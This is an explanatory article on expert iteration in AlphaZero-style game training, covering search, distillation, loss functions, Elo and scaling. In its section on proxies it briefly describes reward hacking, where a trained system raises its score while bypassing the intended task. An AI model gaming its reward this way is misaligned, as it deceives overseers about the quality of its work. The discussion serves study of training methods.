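# Expert Iteration in AlphaZero-Style Game Training: Repeated Selection Against an Exact Objective

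## What is being claimed about game training, and what do the terms mean?

AlphaZero is a game-playing program introduced by the AI company DeepMind in 2017. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone, by playing millions of games against itself. During training, a search looks ahead from each position and finds a better move than the program's neural network would have played unaided. The network then learns to imitate the search, the improved network guides the next search, and the cycle repeats. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) named this pattern expert iteration, describing the slow search as an expert and the fast network as its apprentice.

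*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) showed that 8 or 10 hours of machine time were enough for a program to learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote it. The backgammon program TD-Gammon reached world-class level in 1992 through self-play and some hand-crafted help, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020). In 2016 AlphaGo, whose training had included human games, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1. A year later AlphaGo Zero trained without human games and beat that version of AlphaGo 100–0, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

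AlphaZero applied the same method to more games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) updated the network 700,000 times for each of the three games, using 44 million self-play games in chess, 24 million in shogi and 21 million in Go. After training, AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a world-champion program, and lost none.

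AlphaZero-style training involves a great deal of optimisation against a single score. Elsewhere in machine learning, long optimisation against a score often keeps raising the score while the work gets worse. The question is why game-playing systems seem to avoid this.

### The vocabulary, in noughts and crosses

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to illustrate every term. Two players take turns marking a three-by-three grid, and the first to complete a line wins. The game is *zero-sum* because whatever one player gains, the other loses. It is also a game of *full information* (usually called "perfect information" in the literature) because both players see the whole position at every turn. Chess, shogi and Go have both properties. Poker is not a game of full information because players hide their cards.

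The *outcome*, written $z$, is the result of a finished game under its rules: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, and −1 for a loss.

A *policy* is a rule that gives each legal move in a position a probability. AlphaZero uses a neural network for this, but a policy can be much simpler. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, Michie (1963) described a machine called MENACE, which had one matchbox for each of the 287 distinct positions that the opening player can meet. Each box held coloured beads, one colour per available square. The operator shook the box for the current position, and the bead that rolled to the front determined the move. If a box holds four white beads and two lilac ones, the policy plays the square matched to white with probability 2/3.

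The *value* of a position is its average expected outcome, which depends on who is playing. Michie found that noughts and crosses favours the opener by about 2 to 1 when both players move at random, so the empty board has a positive value for the opener. Its value is 0 between two perfect players, because they always draw. A *value network* is a network, or part of one, that predicts how the game will end from a given position.

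*Self-play* means training on games in which the same system chooses the moves for both sides. Michie also did this, using a Pegasus 2 computer that simulated the matchboxes and played both sides at about one game a second. With both sides learning, play was close to expert after a few hundred games.

Unlike a human player, who might think "if I go here, they have to block there, and then I have two threats", MENACE never looks ahead. A program that looks ahead systematically runs a *tree search*, so named because the continuations branch. A search can follow every branch to the end of the game in noughts and crosses, but not in Go, where Plaat puts the number of positions at around $10^{170}$. AlphaZero uses *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which explores promising continuations one at a time and counts how often it visits each move. A search's *visits*, the number of positions it examines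 before choosing a move, measure its effort.

*Distillation* means training a network to reproduce directly what a slower process, here search, has worked out. Similarly, a beginner at tic-tac-toe might spend five minutes working out that only a reply in the centre avoids a loss against a corner opening, then play the centre at a glance the next time. A *round* is one cycle of search, distillation and renewed search. AlphaZero updates its network continually, so for AlphaZero a round means a stretch of updates that has the same effect as one cycle.

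Strength comes as an *Elo rating*, a number fitted to game results so that the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. If players $a$ and $b$ have ratings $e_a$ and $e_b$, then

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(e_b - e_a)/400}}.$$

Someone who beats a beginner at noughts and crosses in three out of four decisive games would rate about 200 points higher than the beginner. (The AlphaZero paper prints the formula with $e$ in place of 10. A 200-point lead would then correspond to only a 62% chance of winning, which doesn't match the 75% given in the AlphaGo Zero paper.) AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185, and AlphaGo Master, an earlier version that had also learned from human games, rated 4,858. That 327-point gap corresponds to an 87% chance of AlphaGo Zero winning, and it won 89 games in a separate match of 100.

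An Elo rating summarises a player's results against the opponents who took part, so it doesn't measure how the player would do against others.

### Selection pressure

Training makes behaviour that scores well more likely with each round. Michie's computer version, for example, stored the probability of each move as odds and multiplied those odds after every game. A move with odds of 2:3 has a probability of 40%. If a win doubles the odds to 4:3, the probability rises to 57%. Two more wins raise it to 84%, and after ten wins in all, the program plays the move 99.9% of the time.

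The multiplier depends only on the *recorded* result, not on the rules of noughts and crosses. If a careless scorekeeper wrote down a win for Nought whenever Nought held the bottom right corner at the end, the odds of Nought taking that corner would double just as quickly. Ten games later, Nought would take it almost every time, whatever was happening on the rest of the board. Selection pressure reinforces whatever earns the score, including behaviour that earns it only because the scoring is faulty.

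A correct score doesn't guarantee good learning either. Michie twice ran the learner against a random opponent, and neither run reached infallible play, although every game was scored correctly. He blamed the multipliers, which were almost certainly too strong. They made the program adjust too much after a few early games, and later games never fully corrected this.

### Proxies, judges and cheating

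A company wants its helpdesk to solve customers' problems. Solved problems are hard to count, so the manager counts closed tickets instead. The count is a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for what is wanted and may diverge from it. It works well at first because staff mostly close tickets by solving problems. Then staff notice they can close tickets without solving anything, and the count rises while customers get less help. When a trained system does the equivalent, researchers call it *reward hacking*. The system raises the score it is trained on while doing worse at the intended task or bypassing it.

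The manager could instead use a program that learns from past conversations and their customer ratings, then grades every new conversation. This is a *learned reward model*, a network trained on human or other judgements to score outputs, and its score becomes the target of training. For password problems, the manager could use an automatic test of whether the customer can now log in. This is a *verifier*, a program that accepts or rejects an answer. Proof checkers and software tests are the standard examples. The login test is much harder to fool than the learned reward model, but it can't judge advice on which product to buy.

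Developers of language models face the same choice. They turned to learned reward models because people can easily judge many things that nobody knows how to write down as an exact reward, as the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* explains. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called such a reward model a "proxy objective of what looks good to humans", and warned that a model trained against it soon produces answers that score well without being good, so developers have to stop training early.

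Karpathy also imagined DeepMind training AlphaGo this way. In The Decoder's account, *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's secret ingredient may be holding back LLM capabilities*, people would compare Go positions and pick the ones they prefer, and about 100,000 of these comparisons would train a reward model. AlphaGo would then have learned to reach positions that the model scores highly, which would have helped it win only to the extent that those scores tracked winning.

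### The claim

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) contains a recent statement of the standard view: the rules of a game act as a perfect verifier, and with a perfect verifier self-play alone produces superhuman skill, with no human data. The strong form of the claim goes further. **Because the rules settle who won, the loop can run for as many rounds as anyone can pay for, and it will yield only better play.**

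That sentence combines two predictions, that training never teaches the player to cheat the score and that more training keeps helping. The first could be true without the second, since a player might stall permanently at a mediocre level without ever cheating. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's own plain-language account, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe each iteration as a small improvement that also raises the quality of the next games. Their account covers 40 days of training and doesn't establish that the improvement would continue forever.

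People who accept the claim usually credit one or more of these features of games:

1. *Exact results.* The rules turn every finished game into an outcome without anyone's judgement. Three noughts in a line is a win, however ugly the play that led there.
2. *Closed rules.* The player can do nothing except make legal moves. In noughts and crosses on a computer there is no move that rubs out a cross or edits the scoresheet. AlphaZero sets the probability of every illegal move to zero, and its search uses a perfect copy of the rules to work out what each move leads to.
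3. *Self-play opponents.* The opponent improves along with the player. A cheap trap that beats a beginner stops paying once the opponent has learned to see it, so the player has to find something better.

Chess, shogi and Go have all three, so it isn't obvious how much each contributes. Self-play seems the least likely to be enough on its own. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) discusses self-play for language models, in which a proposer sets problems and a solver answers them. When the reward is faulty, self-play can make the fault worse, because the proposer can come to choose problems that amplify the false signal the solver learns from.

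### The doubts

The outcome $z$ can be exact and still not match what people intended. It treats a half-point win in Go the same as a rout. A parent who asks for a program to teach a child noughts and crosses probably doesn't want one that never lets the child win, but training on $z$ leads to such a program. Making $z$ exact also required choosing a scoring rule that a computer could apply to any final position. AlphaGo Zero trained under Tromp-Taylor scoring because the rules people use are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their borders. Silver and colleagues used Chinese rules for evaluation games, so the training rule differed slightly from the evaluation rule.

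A player can also be strong and still exploitable. *Exploitability* is how much the best possible opponent could gain against a fixed player beyond the game's value under perfect play. In noughts and crosses that value is 0, so a player who never loses has an exploitability of 0. Suppose a player beats every beginner in town but always falls for one particular fork. The player's Elo rating among them is excellent, but the exploitability is 1, the maximum, if an opponent who knows about the fork can force it every time. Exploitability remains a concern in Go, where researchers have found ways to beat very strong programs reliably.

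Strong play also doesn't have to be perfect play, which means choosing a best move in every legal position. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp, two games with exact solvers. In Chomp, players take turns biting pieces out of a rectangular grid, and whoever must take the poisoned corner square loses. Across 60 self-play games of Connect Four, 79% of the plain program's moves agreed with the solver, but every game contained a mistake, and the first one usually came within the first two moves. On a 10 × 11 Chomp board, the agreement was 47%.

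The Connect Four figure may slightly overstate the program's mistakes. The solver ranks quick wins above slow ones, while $z$ counts them the same, so some of the moves counted as mistakes could still win. This can't explain all of them, because Kong and colleagues also saw the program drift between winning, drawn and lost positions within a single game. Chomp doesn't have this ambiguity, because a move from a winning position either keeps the win or gives it away.

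Chomp and Connect Four both had exact results, closed rules and self-play opponents. Kong and colleagues added a term that trained the network towards the solver's best moves, and left self-play and search unchanged. The program then played all 60 of its games on the 10 × 11 Chomp board without a mistake. In Connect Four, the same term raised agreement from 79% to 85%, but the program still played no perfect games.

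## How does one round of search and distillation work?

Anthony and colleagues set out expert iteration as an eight-line algorithm, writing $\hat\pi$ for the apprentice network's policy and $\pi^*$ for the expert search. The first two lines create an initial apprentice $\hat\pi_0$ and build an expert $\pi^*_0$ around it. Round $i$ then has four steps:

1. *Sample positions.* The apprentice $\hat\pi_{i-1}$ plays games against itself, and the program saves a set of positions $S_i$ from them.
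2. *Run the expert.* The expert $\pi^*_{i-1}$ searches from each saved position. The result of the search becomes the training target for that position, and the position–target pairs form a dataset $D_i$.
3. *Train the apprentice.* A new network $\hat\pi_i$ learns to produce the target directly from the position, without searching.
4. *Rebuild the expert.* The search algorithm stays the same, but $\hat\pi_i$ now guides it. This combination is the new expert $\pi^*_i$.

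The positions come from the apprentice's games because the apprentice plays much faster than the expert and its games contain the kinds of position it will have to handle later. Anthony and colleagues saved only one position per game because positions from the same game resemble each other, so a second one would have added less information than a position from a new game.

Unlike ordinary imitation learning, expert iteration rebuilds the expert, so the apprentice has a stronger player to copy in the next round. If the expert never changed, the apprentice would have little to gain once it had caught up.

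The improvement from one round depends on how much stronger the expert is than the apprentice and how much of that difference the training recovers, so the network learns nothing from a search that only confirms its own choices.

### Copying visit counts instead of moves

Anthony and colleagues tested all this on Hex, using a 9 × 9 board of hexagonal cells. Each player tries to join two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain of stones.

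The first expert was MCTS with no network, running 10,000 simulations per move. Each simulation follows promising moves down the tree, then plays random moves until the game ends (a *rollout*). The search records the result for every move it followed in the tree. After the last simulation, it plays the move with the most visits.

The obvious target for the apprentice is that most-visited move, $a^*$. The alternative is to copy the share of visits that each move received, $n(s,a)/n(s)$, where $n(s,a)$ counts the visits to move $a$ in position $s$ and $n(s)$ is the total. The two losses are

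$$L_{\text{move}} = -\log \hat\pi(a^*|s), \qquad L_{\text{visits}} = -\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)} \log \hat\pi(a|s).$$

Suppose one move gets 4,900 visits, another gets 4,800 and the rest share 300. The search found little difference between the top two, yet the chosen-move target is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The visit-count targets are 0.49 and 0.48, so swapping the network's probabilities for the two moves would barely change the loss. If one move had received 9,500 visits, a network that gave it a low probability would have a high loss with either target. Training on visit counts therefore concentrates the network's limited accuracy on positions where a wrong move is a serious mistake.

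Two networks were trained on the same 100,000 positions, one to predict the expert's chosen move and the other to match the search's visit counts. The visit-count network was slightly worse at predicting the expert's move (47.7% errors against 47.0%), but it played 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger, a modest gain equivalent to winning about 57% of games against the other network. Visit counts are also preferable because the rebuilt search in the next round will use the network's probability for every legal move, including moves that the current expert didn't choose.

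Three more batches of 100,000 positions added another 120 Elo points. The network, without lookahead, then won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search it had learned from, so distillation had recovered essentially the whole difference in playing strength.

### Putting the network back into the search

Plain MCTS chooses which move to explore with a formula called UCT, which adds a move's average result so far to a bonus for moves that have had few visits. To rebuild the expert, Anthony and colleagues added a second bonus from the network:

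$$\text{UCT}(s,a) + w_a\,\frac{\hat\pi(a|s)}{n(s,a)+1}, \qquad w_a = 100.$$

The network's bonus dominates at first and fades as visits accumulate, so the search can overrule a bad suggestion.

The guided search won 97% of its games against plain search with the same number of simulations. Running the network halved the search's speed, so plain search could have done twice as many simulations in the same time. But plain search with twice the simulations won only 56% of its games against plain search with the original number. Doubling the simulations raised playing strength by about 40 Elo points, compared with about 600 from adding the network.

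Anthony and colleagues then compared the full loop with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that learns from the network's own games without search. Across five training runs, expert iteration learned stronger policies with the same number of network evaluations, and it improved at every iteration. They attribute this stability to the search, which considers several replies to each move it recommends, so its plans don't overfit to the current opponent. Smaller, more frequent rounds that reused earlier data worked substantially better than three large rounds.

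Adding a value network in a longer run made both the expert and the apprentice stronger. Apprentices from late in that run, playing without search, comfortably beat experts from early in it.

The final expert iteration program played MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program with a hand-made theorem prover that discards provably inferior moves. With 10,000 iterations per move on each side, the expert iteration program won 75.3% of games. It won 59.3% when MoHex had 100,000 iterations per move, and 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds per move and a parallel endgame solver. The expert iteration program searched for about 0.3 seconds per move.

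MoHex 2.0, however, was about 250 Elo points stronger than MoHex 1.0 on an 11 × 11 board. In *Policy Gradient Search* (2019), Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues later trained a player that beat MoHex 2.0 on the 9 × 9 board. They used expert iteration with a search that builds no tree, so MCTS is not the only possible expert.

### AlphaZero's search

AlphaZero merges the first two steps by using search to choose the moves in its self-play games, so every position already comes with a search result for the network to copy. This single network, with weights $\theta$, takes a position $s$ and returns a policy $\mathbf{p}$ and a value $v$, its prediction of the outcome $z$.

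Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest score under a rule called PUCT:

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value that earlier simulations found after move $a$, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits to that move. $P(s,a)$ is the *prior*, the probability that the network assigned to the move before any search. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets the weight of the second term.

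When a simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the network evaluates it once, and the search includes the value $v$ in the averages of all the moves that led there. Silver and Hassabis point out that, unlike earlier versions of AlphaGo, the search doesn't play random games to the end. If a simulation reaches a finished game, the search uses the exact result given by the rules.

In this example, a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with network priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. We set $c_{\text{puct}} = 1$ to keep the arithmetic simple. For the first 100 simulations, all three moves have an average value of 0.20, so the visits follow the priors. Then the search finds a strong continuation after C, and C's average rises to 0.30 and stays there.

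| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior $P$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Visits after 100 simulations | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Average value $Q$ after the discovery | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| PUCT score after the discovery | 0.298 | 0.297 | 0.391 |
| Visits after 800 simulations | 160 | 80 | 560 |
| PUCT score after 800 simulations | 0.305 | 0.305 | 0.305 |
| Share of visits $\pi$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

C now has the highest score, so it gets the next simulation and most of those that follow. Each visit shrinks C's bonus, until the three scores are about equal. C ends up with 70% of the visits, though the network had assigned it a probability of 10%.

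During training, AlphaZero picks its move at random in proportion to the visits, so here it would play C 70% of the time. It also mixes random noise into the priors at the current position, which gives moves with very low priors some chance of a visit. In matches, it plays the most-visited move.

### The loss, worked through

After the game, the program stores each position with its visit shares $\boldsymbol\pi$ and the outcome $z$ from the point of view of the player to move. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

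$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2.$$

The middle term is the policy loss, the same visit-count loss that Anthony and colleagues used. In the example it is

$$-(0.2\ln 0.6 + 0.1\ln 0.3 + 0.7\ln 0.1) \approx 1.83.$$

The cross-entropy loss has a minimum of about 0.80, which it reaches when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares. The excess of 1.03 is the *KL divergence* between the two distributions, a measure of how much they differ. Training reduces this excess by raising the probability of C and lowering the probabilities of A and B.

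The first term is the value loss. Suppose the network predicted $v = +0.3$ and the player to move went on to lose, so $z = -1$. The value loss is $(-1-0.3)^2 = 1.69$, and training pushes $v$ down. One defeat doesn't show that the prediction was wrong, because in a game without draws, a value of +0.3 means winning 65% of the time and losing 35%. Squared error is smallest when $v$ equals the average outcome, and estimating that average takes many games.

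The last term penalises large weights, which helps to prevent overfitting. In AlphaGo Zero its constant $c$ was only 0.0001.

**The outcome $z$ appears only in the value loss.** The policy's target comes from the search, so training still makes C more likely even though the player lost this game. In MENACE, the result of a game directly changed the odds of the moves played in it. In AlphaZero, game results affect the policy indirectly by changing $v$, which later searches use to decide which moves get the visits. A wrong $v$ can therefore misdirect the policy until enough results have corrected it.

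### Testing the new player, or not

In AlphaGo Zero, each new network also had to pass a test before it could generate training games. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues saved a copy of the network every 1,000 training steps and played it against the best network so far. Both sides searched with 1,600 simulations per move. If the new network won more than 55% of 400 games, it became the best player and generated the next self-play games, in batches of 25,000.

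"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" required a new network to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best network, "to avoid selecting on noise alone". Two equally strong networks rarely split 400 games evenly, but a new network that was no stronger would win more than 220 only about 2% of the time. The test also rejected many real improvements. A network that is 20 Elo points stronger should win about 53% of its games, so it would pass less than one time in five. The test controlled only which network generated the games, and training continued from the latest weights either way, which limited the harm from rejecting a stronger network.

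AlphaZero dropped the test of whether the new player beats the old one. It keeps one network, updates it continually, and always uses the latest weights for self-play. Without the test, the improvement has to come from the search targets and the game results.

Anthony and colleagues also did without such a test in Hex, where it would have taken too much computation, and found that they didn't need it. In Go, AlphaZero won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. This shows that the loop can reach that level without the test, but it isn't a clean comparison of the two designs, since AlphaZero also used larger training batches and generated more games.

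### Training scale and the matches with Stockfish

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero with 700,000 updates, each on a batch of 4,096 positions. That comes to about 2.9 billion training positions per game, counting repeats. Each self-play move used 800 simulations, which took about 40 milliseconds in chess.

AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) to generate games and 64 to train the network. Silver, Hubert and colleagues later gave the number of training TPUs as 16 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018). Chess training took nine hours, and AlphaZero's rating passed Stockfish's after four.

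AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 of its 100 chess games against Stockfish in 2017. If a draw counts as half a win, its score was 64%, or a lead of about 100 Elo points. AlphaZero also beat Elmo, a champion shogi program, with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses.

Chess programmers objected to the match conditions. AlphaZero and Stockfish each had exactly one minute per move, although Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into determining when it should spend longer on a move. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, Stockfish also had only 1 GiB of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, said this was far too small for the number of processor threads, and that the version was a year old. Others objected to the hardware, because AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on ordinary processors.

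The 2018 paper reported a rematch of 1,000 games. Each side now had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in its championship matches, with 32 GB of memory for stored positions. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, for a score of about 57%, or a lead of roughly 50 Elo points. This lead was about half as large as under the earlier conditions, so the objections were partly justified, but AlphaZero was still clearly stronger. It also beat Stockfish when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

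The hardware objection is harder to settle. In the DeepMind blog post *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) compared the speed of one TPU to that of a commodity graphics card. But AlphaZero had four TPUs, and Stockfish at the time couldn't use either kind of chip, so there was no obvious way to give both programs equal hardware.

AlphaZero also won matches against a newer development version of Stockfish and against a version with a strong opening book, a stored library of good first moves. With the book, Stockfish won a substantial number of games in which AlphaZero played Black, according to Chess.com's report, *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*. Some of those losses may be due to the match design, which required AlphaZero to randomise its opening moves slightly to avoid repeating games. In 2020, Stockfish adopted a neural network for evaluating positions,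 and it is now much stronger than the versions AlphaZero beat.

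## Why do the gains compound from round to round?

AlphaZero's loop is an approximate version of *policy iteration*, a classic algorithm that alternates between two steps. *Policy evaluation* computes the value of each position if both players follow the current policy. *Policy improvement* then changes the policy to pick the move with the best value in each position. Changing the policy also changes the values of the positions, so the two steps repeat.

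In noughts and crosses, a computer can do both steps exactly by keeping a table of every position. After $k$ rounds, the program plays perfectly whenever $k$ or fewer squares are empty. In the next round, every move from a position with $k+1$ empty squares leads to a position that the program already plays perfectly, so the values of those moves are exact and the program chooses correctly. By the ninth round at the latest, it plays perfectly from the empty board.

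A *policy-improvement operator* is any procedure that takes a policy and returns one at least as good. Choosing the highest-valued move qualifies if the values are exact and the opponent keeps to the old policy. Switching only the next move to the highest-valued one can't lower the expected result, and neither can switching each later move in turn.

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's search as a policy-improvement operator because it usually selects much stronger moves than the network alone. The games played with search also serve as policy evaluation, since each result $z$ is a sample of how well the searching player does. Training then fits the network to both the search's move choices and the game results. Go has far too many positions to store in a table, so the network has to generalise to positions that no search has examined.

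### When does a round help?

Let $n_i$ be the network's Elo rating without search after round $i$. Search adds $g_i$ points to it, and the next network falls $d_i$ points short of the search it copies. Then

$$n_{i+1} = n_i + g_i - d_i.$$

A round helps if $g_i$ is larger than $d_i$. In the Hex experiments by Anthony and colleagues, for example, $d$ was about zero in the first round and $g$ was about 600 in the next.

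A more accurate search target doesn't always produce a larger gain. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on eight graphics cards and tried to save computation by predicting which positions needed less search. The resulting targets agreed more closely with a very deep search than targets from uniform search with about the same total effort. Yet the players trained on them were roughly 60–100 Elo points weaker than comparable ones. More than a third of positions received only about 36% of the normal search budget, and their targets were close to what the network would have played anyway. Braun tentatively suggests that such targets can be accurate and still teach the network little.

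Training loss is also a poor guide to $d$. Braun's system at first used it to decide when a larger network should replace a smaller one, and as a result accepted a replacement that was about 270 Elo points weaker. The larger network had trained for longer on the same stored positions, so it fitted them better without playing better. Braun then switched to using matches to decide.

### What visit counts approximate

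By the end of a search, AlphaZero has a value estimate for every move it visited. It could train the network to play the highest-valued move, but it uses the visit shares instead. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that these shares approximate the solution of a precise problem. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the network's policy, $q(a)$ the search's value for move $a$, and $y$ any candidate policy. The problem is to find the $y$ that maximises

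$$\sum_a q(a)\,y(a) - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta, y), \qquad \lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of visits, $|A|$ is the number of legal moves, and $c$ is the exploration constant in the search rule. The first term favours moves with high values, and the second penalises departures from the network's prior. The penalty's weight $\lambda_N$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so quadrupling the visits roughly halves it. Without the penalty, the best $y$ puts all its probability on the highest-valued move, as in the improvement step of policy iteration.

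*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) shows that if we drop the "1+" in the search rule, a move's PUCT score equals the rate at which the objective rises when that move gets more probability. At the maximum, all the scores must be equal, because otherwise moving probability from a low-scoring move to a high-scoring one would raise the objective further. The search always visits the move with the highest score, and each visit lowers that move's bonus, so the scores move closer together.

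The exact solution is

$$\bar\pi(a) = \lambda_N\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\alpha - q(a)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the common score, set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Consider again the three-move example from the previous section, where move C had a prior of 10% and a value of 0.30, against 0.20 for the other two. With those values, the formula gives C 33% after 100 visits, 70% after 800 and 97% after 80,000. The 70% matches the visit share in the example.

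But at 100 visits, C's actual share was still 10%, because the search had only just found the strong continuation. Visit counts lag behind new discoveries, and they are coarse when there are few visits. Grill and colleagues therefore tried using the exact solution in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of its environment instead of being given the rules. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, this helped a lot with 5 simulations per move and only slightly with 50.

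### How search can make the policy worse

A search with few visits gives a coarse target, and it can also choose worse moves than the network's own policy would. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves. Their true values are 0, 0 and 1, and the network assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling a move from the network's policy earns 0.2 on average. If a search has two visits and spends them on the two most probable moves, it never looks at the third, so it chooses one of the first two and earns 0.

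Without the random noise it adds at the root, AlphaZero's rule would also visit the first two moves here. The visit shares would be 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and training on them would make the best move even less likely to be visited next time. The noise sometimes leads the search to try such a move, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement, since it can also worsen an already optimal policy.

Danihelka and colleagues changed how the search picks moves to examine. They add a random number $g(a)$, drawn from a distribution called the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each move's probability. Picking the move with the highest total is equivalent to sampling from the network's policy, and picking the top $n$ gives a sample of $n$ different moves. The search evaluates these and plays the one with the highest

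$$g(a) + \log\pi(a) + \sigma(q(a)),$$

where $\sigma$ is any increasing function.

This guarantees that the expected value is at least as high as the network's own, if the values $q$ are correct. Without the last term, the chosen move would be a sample from the network's policy. Adding $\sigma(q(a))$ can change that choice only to a move whose value is at least as high. In the three-move example, two samples include the best move 49% of the time, so the expected value is between 0.2 and 0.49, depending on how much weight $\sigma$ gives to the values.

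The network then learns from a new target,

$$\pi'(a) \propto \pi(a)\exp(\sigma(q(a))),$$

in which each unvisited move gets the policy's average value as a stand-in for its unknown $q$. This target has the same guarantee.

In 9 × 9 Go, ordinary MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with 2. Both used 800 simulations in the evaluation games. On the 19 × 19 board, with 400 simulations in training, the Gumbel version only matched or slightly exceeded ordinary MuZero. AlphaZero's original rule works well when it has many visits, so the lack of a guarantee did little harm at the scale of DeepMind's main runs.

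### From 1% to 99.6% in ten rounds

The Gumbel target makes it easy to calculate how small gains build up. Suppose a position has one better move and the network plays it 1% of the time. Its log-odds are $\ln(0.01/0.99) \approx -4.6$. Each round adds the difference between $\sigma(q)$ for this move and $\sigma(q)$ for the alternatives, which we'll set to 1. (This needn't be a large advantage. With the settings that Danihelka and colleagues used in Go, a difference of 0.01 in value adds one unit once the most-visited move has 50 visits.)

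| Rounds | Log-odds | Probability of the better move | Probability if the network learns only half of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | −3.6 | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| 3 | −1.6 | 17% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 60% | 11% |
| 7 | 2.4 | 92% | 25% |
| 10 | 5.4 | 99.6% | 60% |

One round barely changes how the program plays. If every search started from the original network, each would give the better move a probability of 2.7%, no matter how many rounds we ran. The probability reaches 99.6% only because each search starts from the network trained in the previous round. In the final column, poor distillation doubles the number of rounds needed.

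The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total, because it keeps the new policy close to the latest network, which has itself moved since the round before. If we swap the order of the two policies in the KL term, the exact solution takes the same exponential form as the Gumbel target. If the values stay unchanged, ten rounds then have the same effect as one round with a tenth of the penalty.

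Treating the advantage as fixed is a simplification. In self-play the opponent uses the same network, so it may learn to answer the move, which would shrink the advantage. The alternative moves can also improve as the network learns to follow them up.

**The calculation is the same whether or not the move is actually better.** If the search overrates a losing move by the same amount in every round, that move also goes from 1% to 60% in five rounds and 99.6% in ten. The guarantee from Danihelka and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it assumes correct values. A short-lived error does much less damage. If the search corrects the mistake after three rounds, when the move is at 17%, and then counts one unit against it per round, the move is back to 1% after three more. Experiments with flawed judges have measured the harm from uncorrected errors.

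### Measured growth

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. Silver and colleagues found that its Elo rating rose smoothly throughout, without the oscillations or catastrophic forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect. After three hours, the program was greedily capturing stones like a human beginner. After 36 hours, it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol.

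"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" also compares AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same architecture trained to imitate human experts. The imitator started out stronger and predicted professional moves more accurately, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero's training games improved as it did, while the imitator kept learning from the same set of human games.

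A second run trained a larger network for 40 days and generated 29 million games. In the final tournament, the network's rating was 1,446 points higher than AlphaGo Lee's.

We can't tell from these two runs how strength depends on computation, because the network, the training time and the evaluation conditions all differed. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied this systematically in Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, varying the network size and training length, and saved 2,800 snapshots. Elo ratings are relative, so he set perfect play to zero, using a version of MoHex that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9.

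The strength of the best model at each level of training compute rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, until it approached perfect play. A player with twice the training compute of its opponent should therefore win about 70% of games, which Jones rounds to two thirds. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. The best 9 × 9 model still reached that level in a little under three hours on one graphics card.

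Jones also varied the amount of search after training. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a player could keep the same strength with about one-fifteenth as much search per move. Through distillation, the network had learned to do work that previously required search, which is the purpose of the loop.

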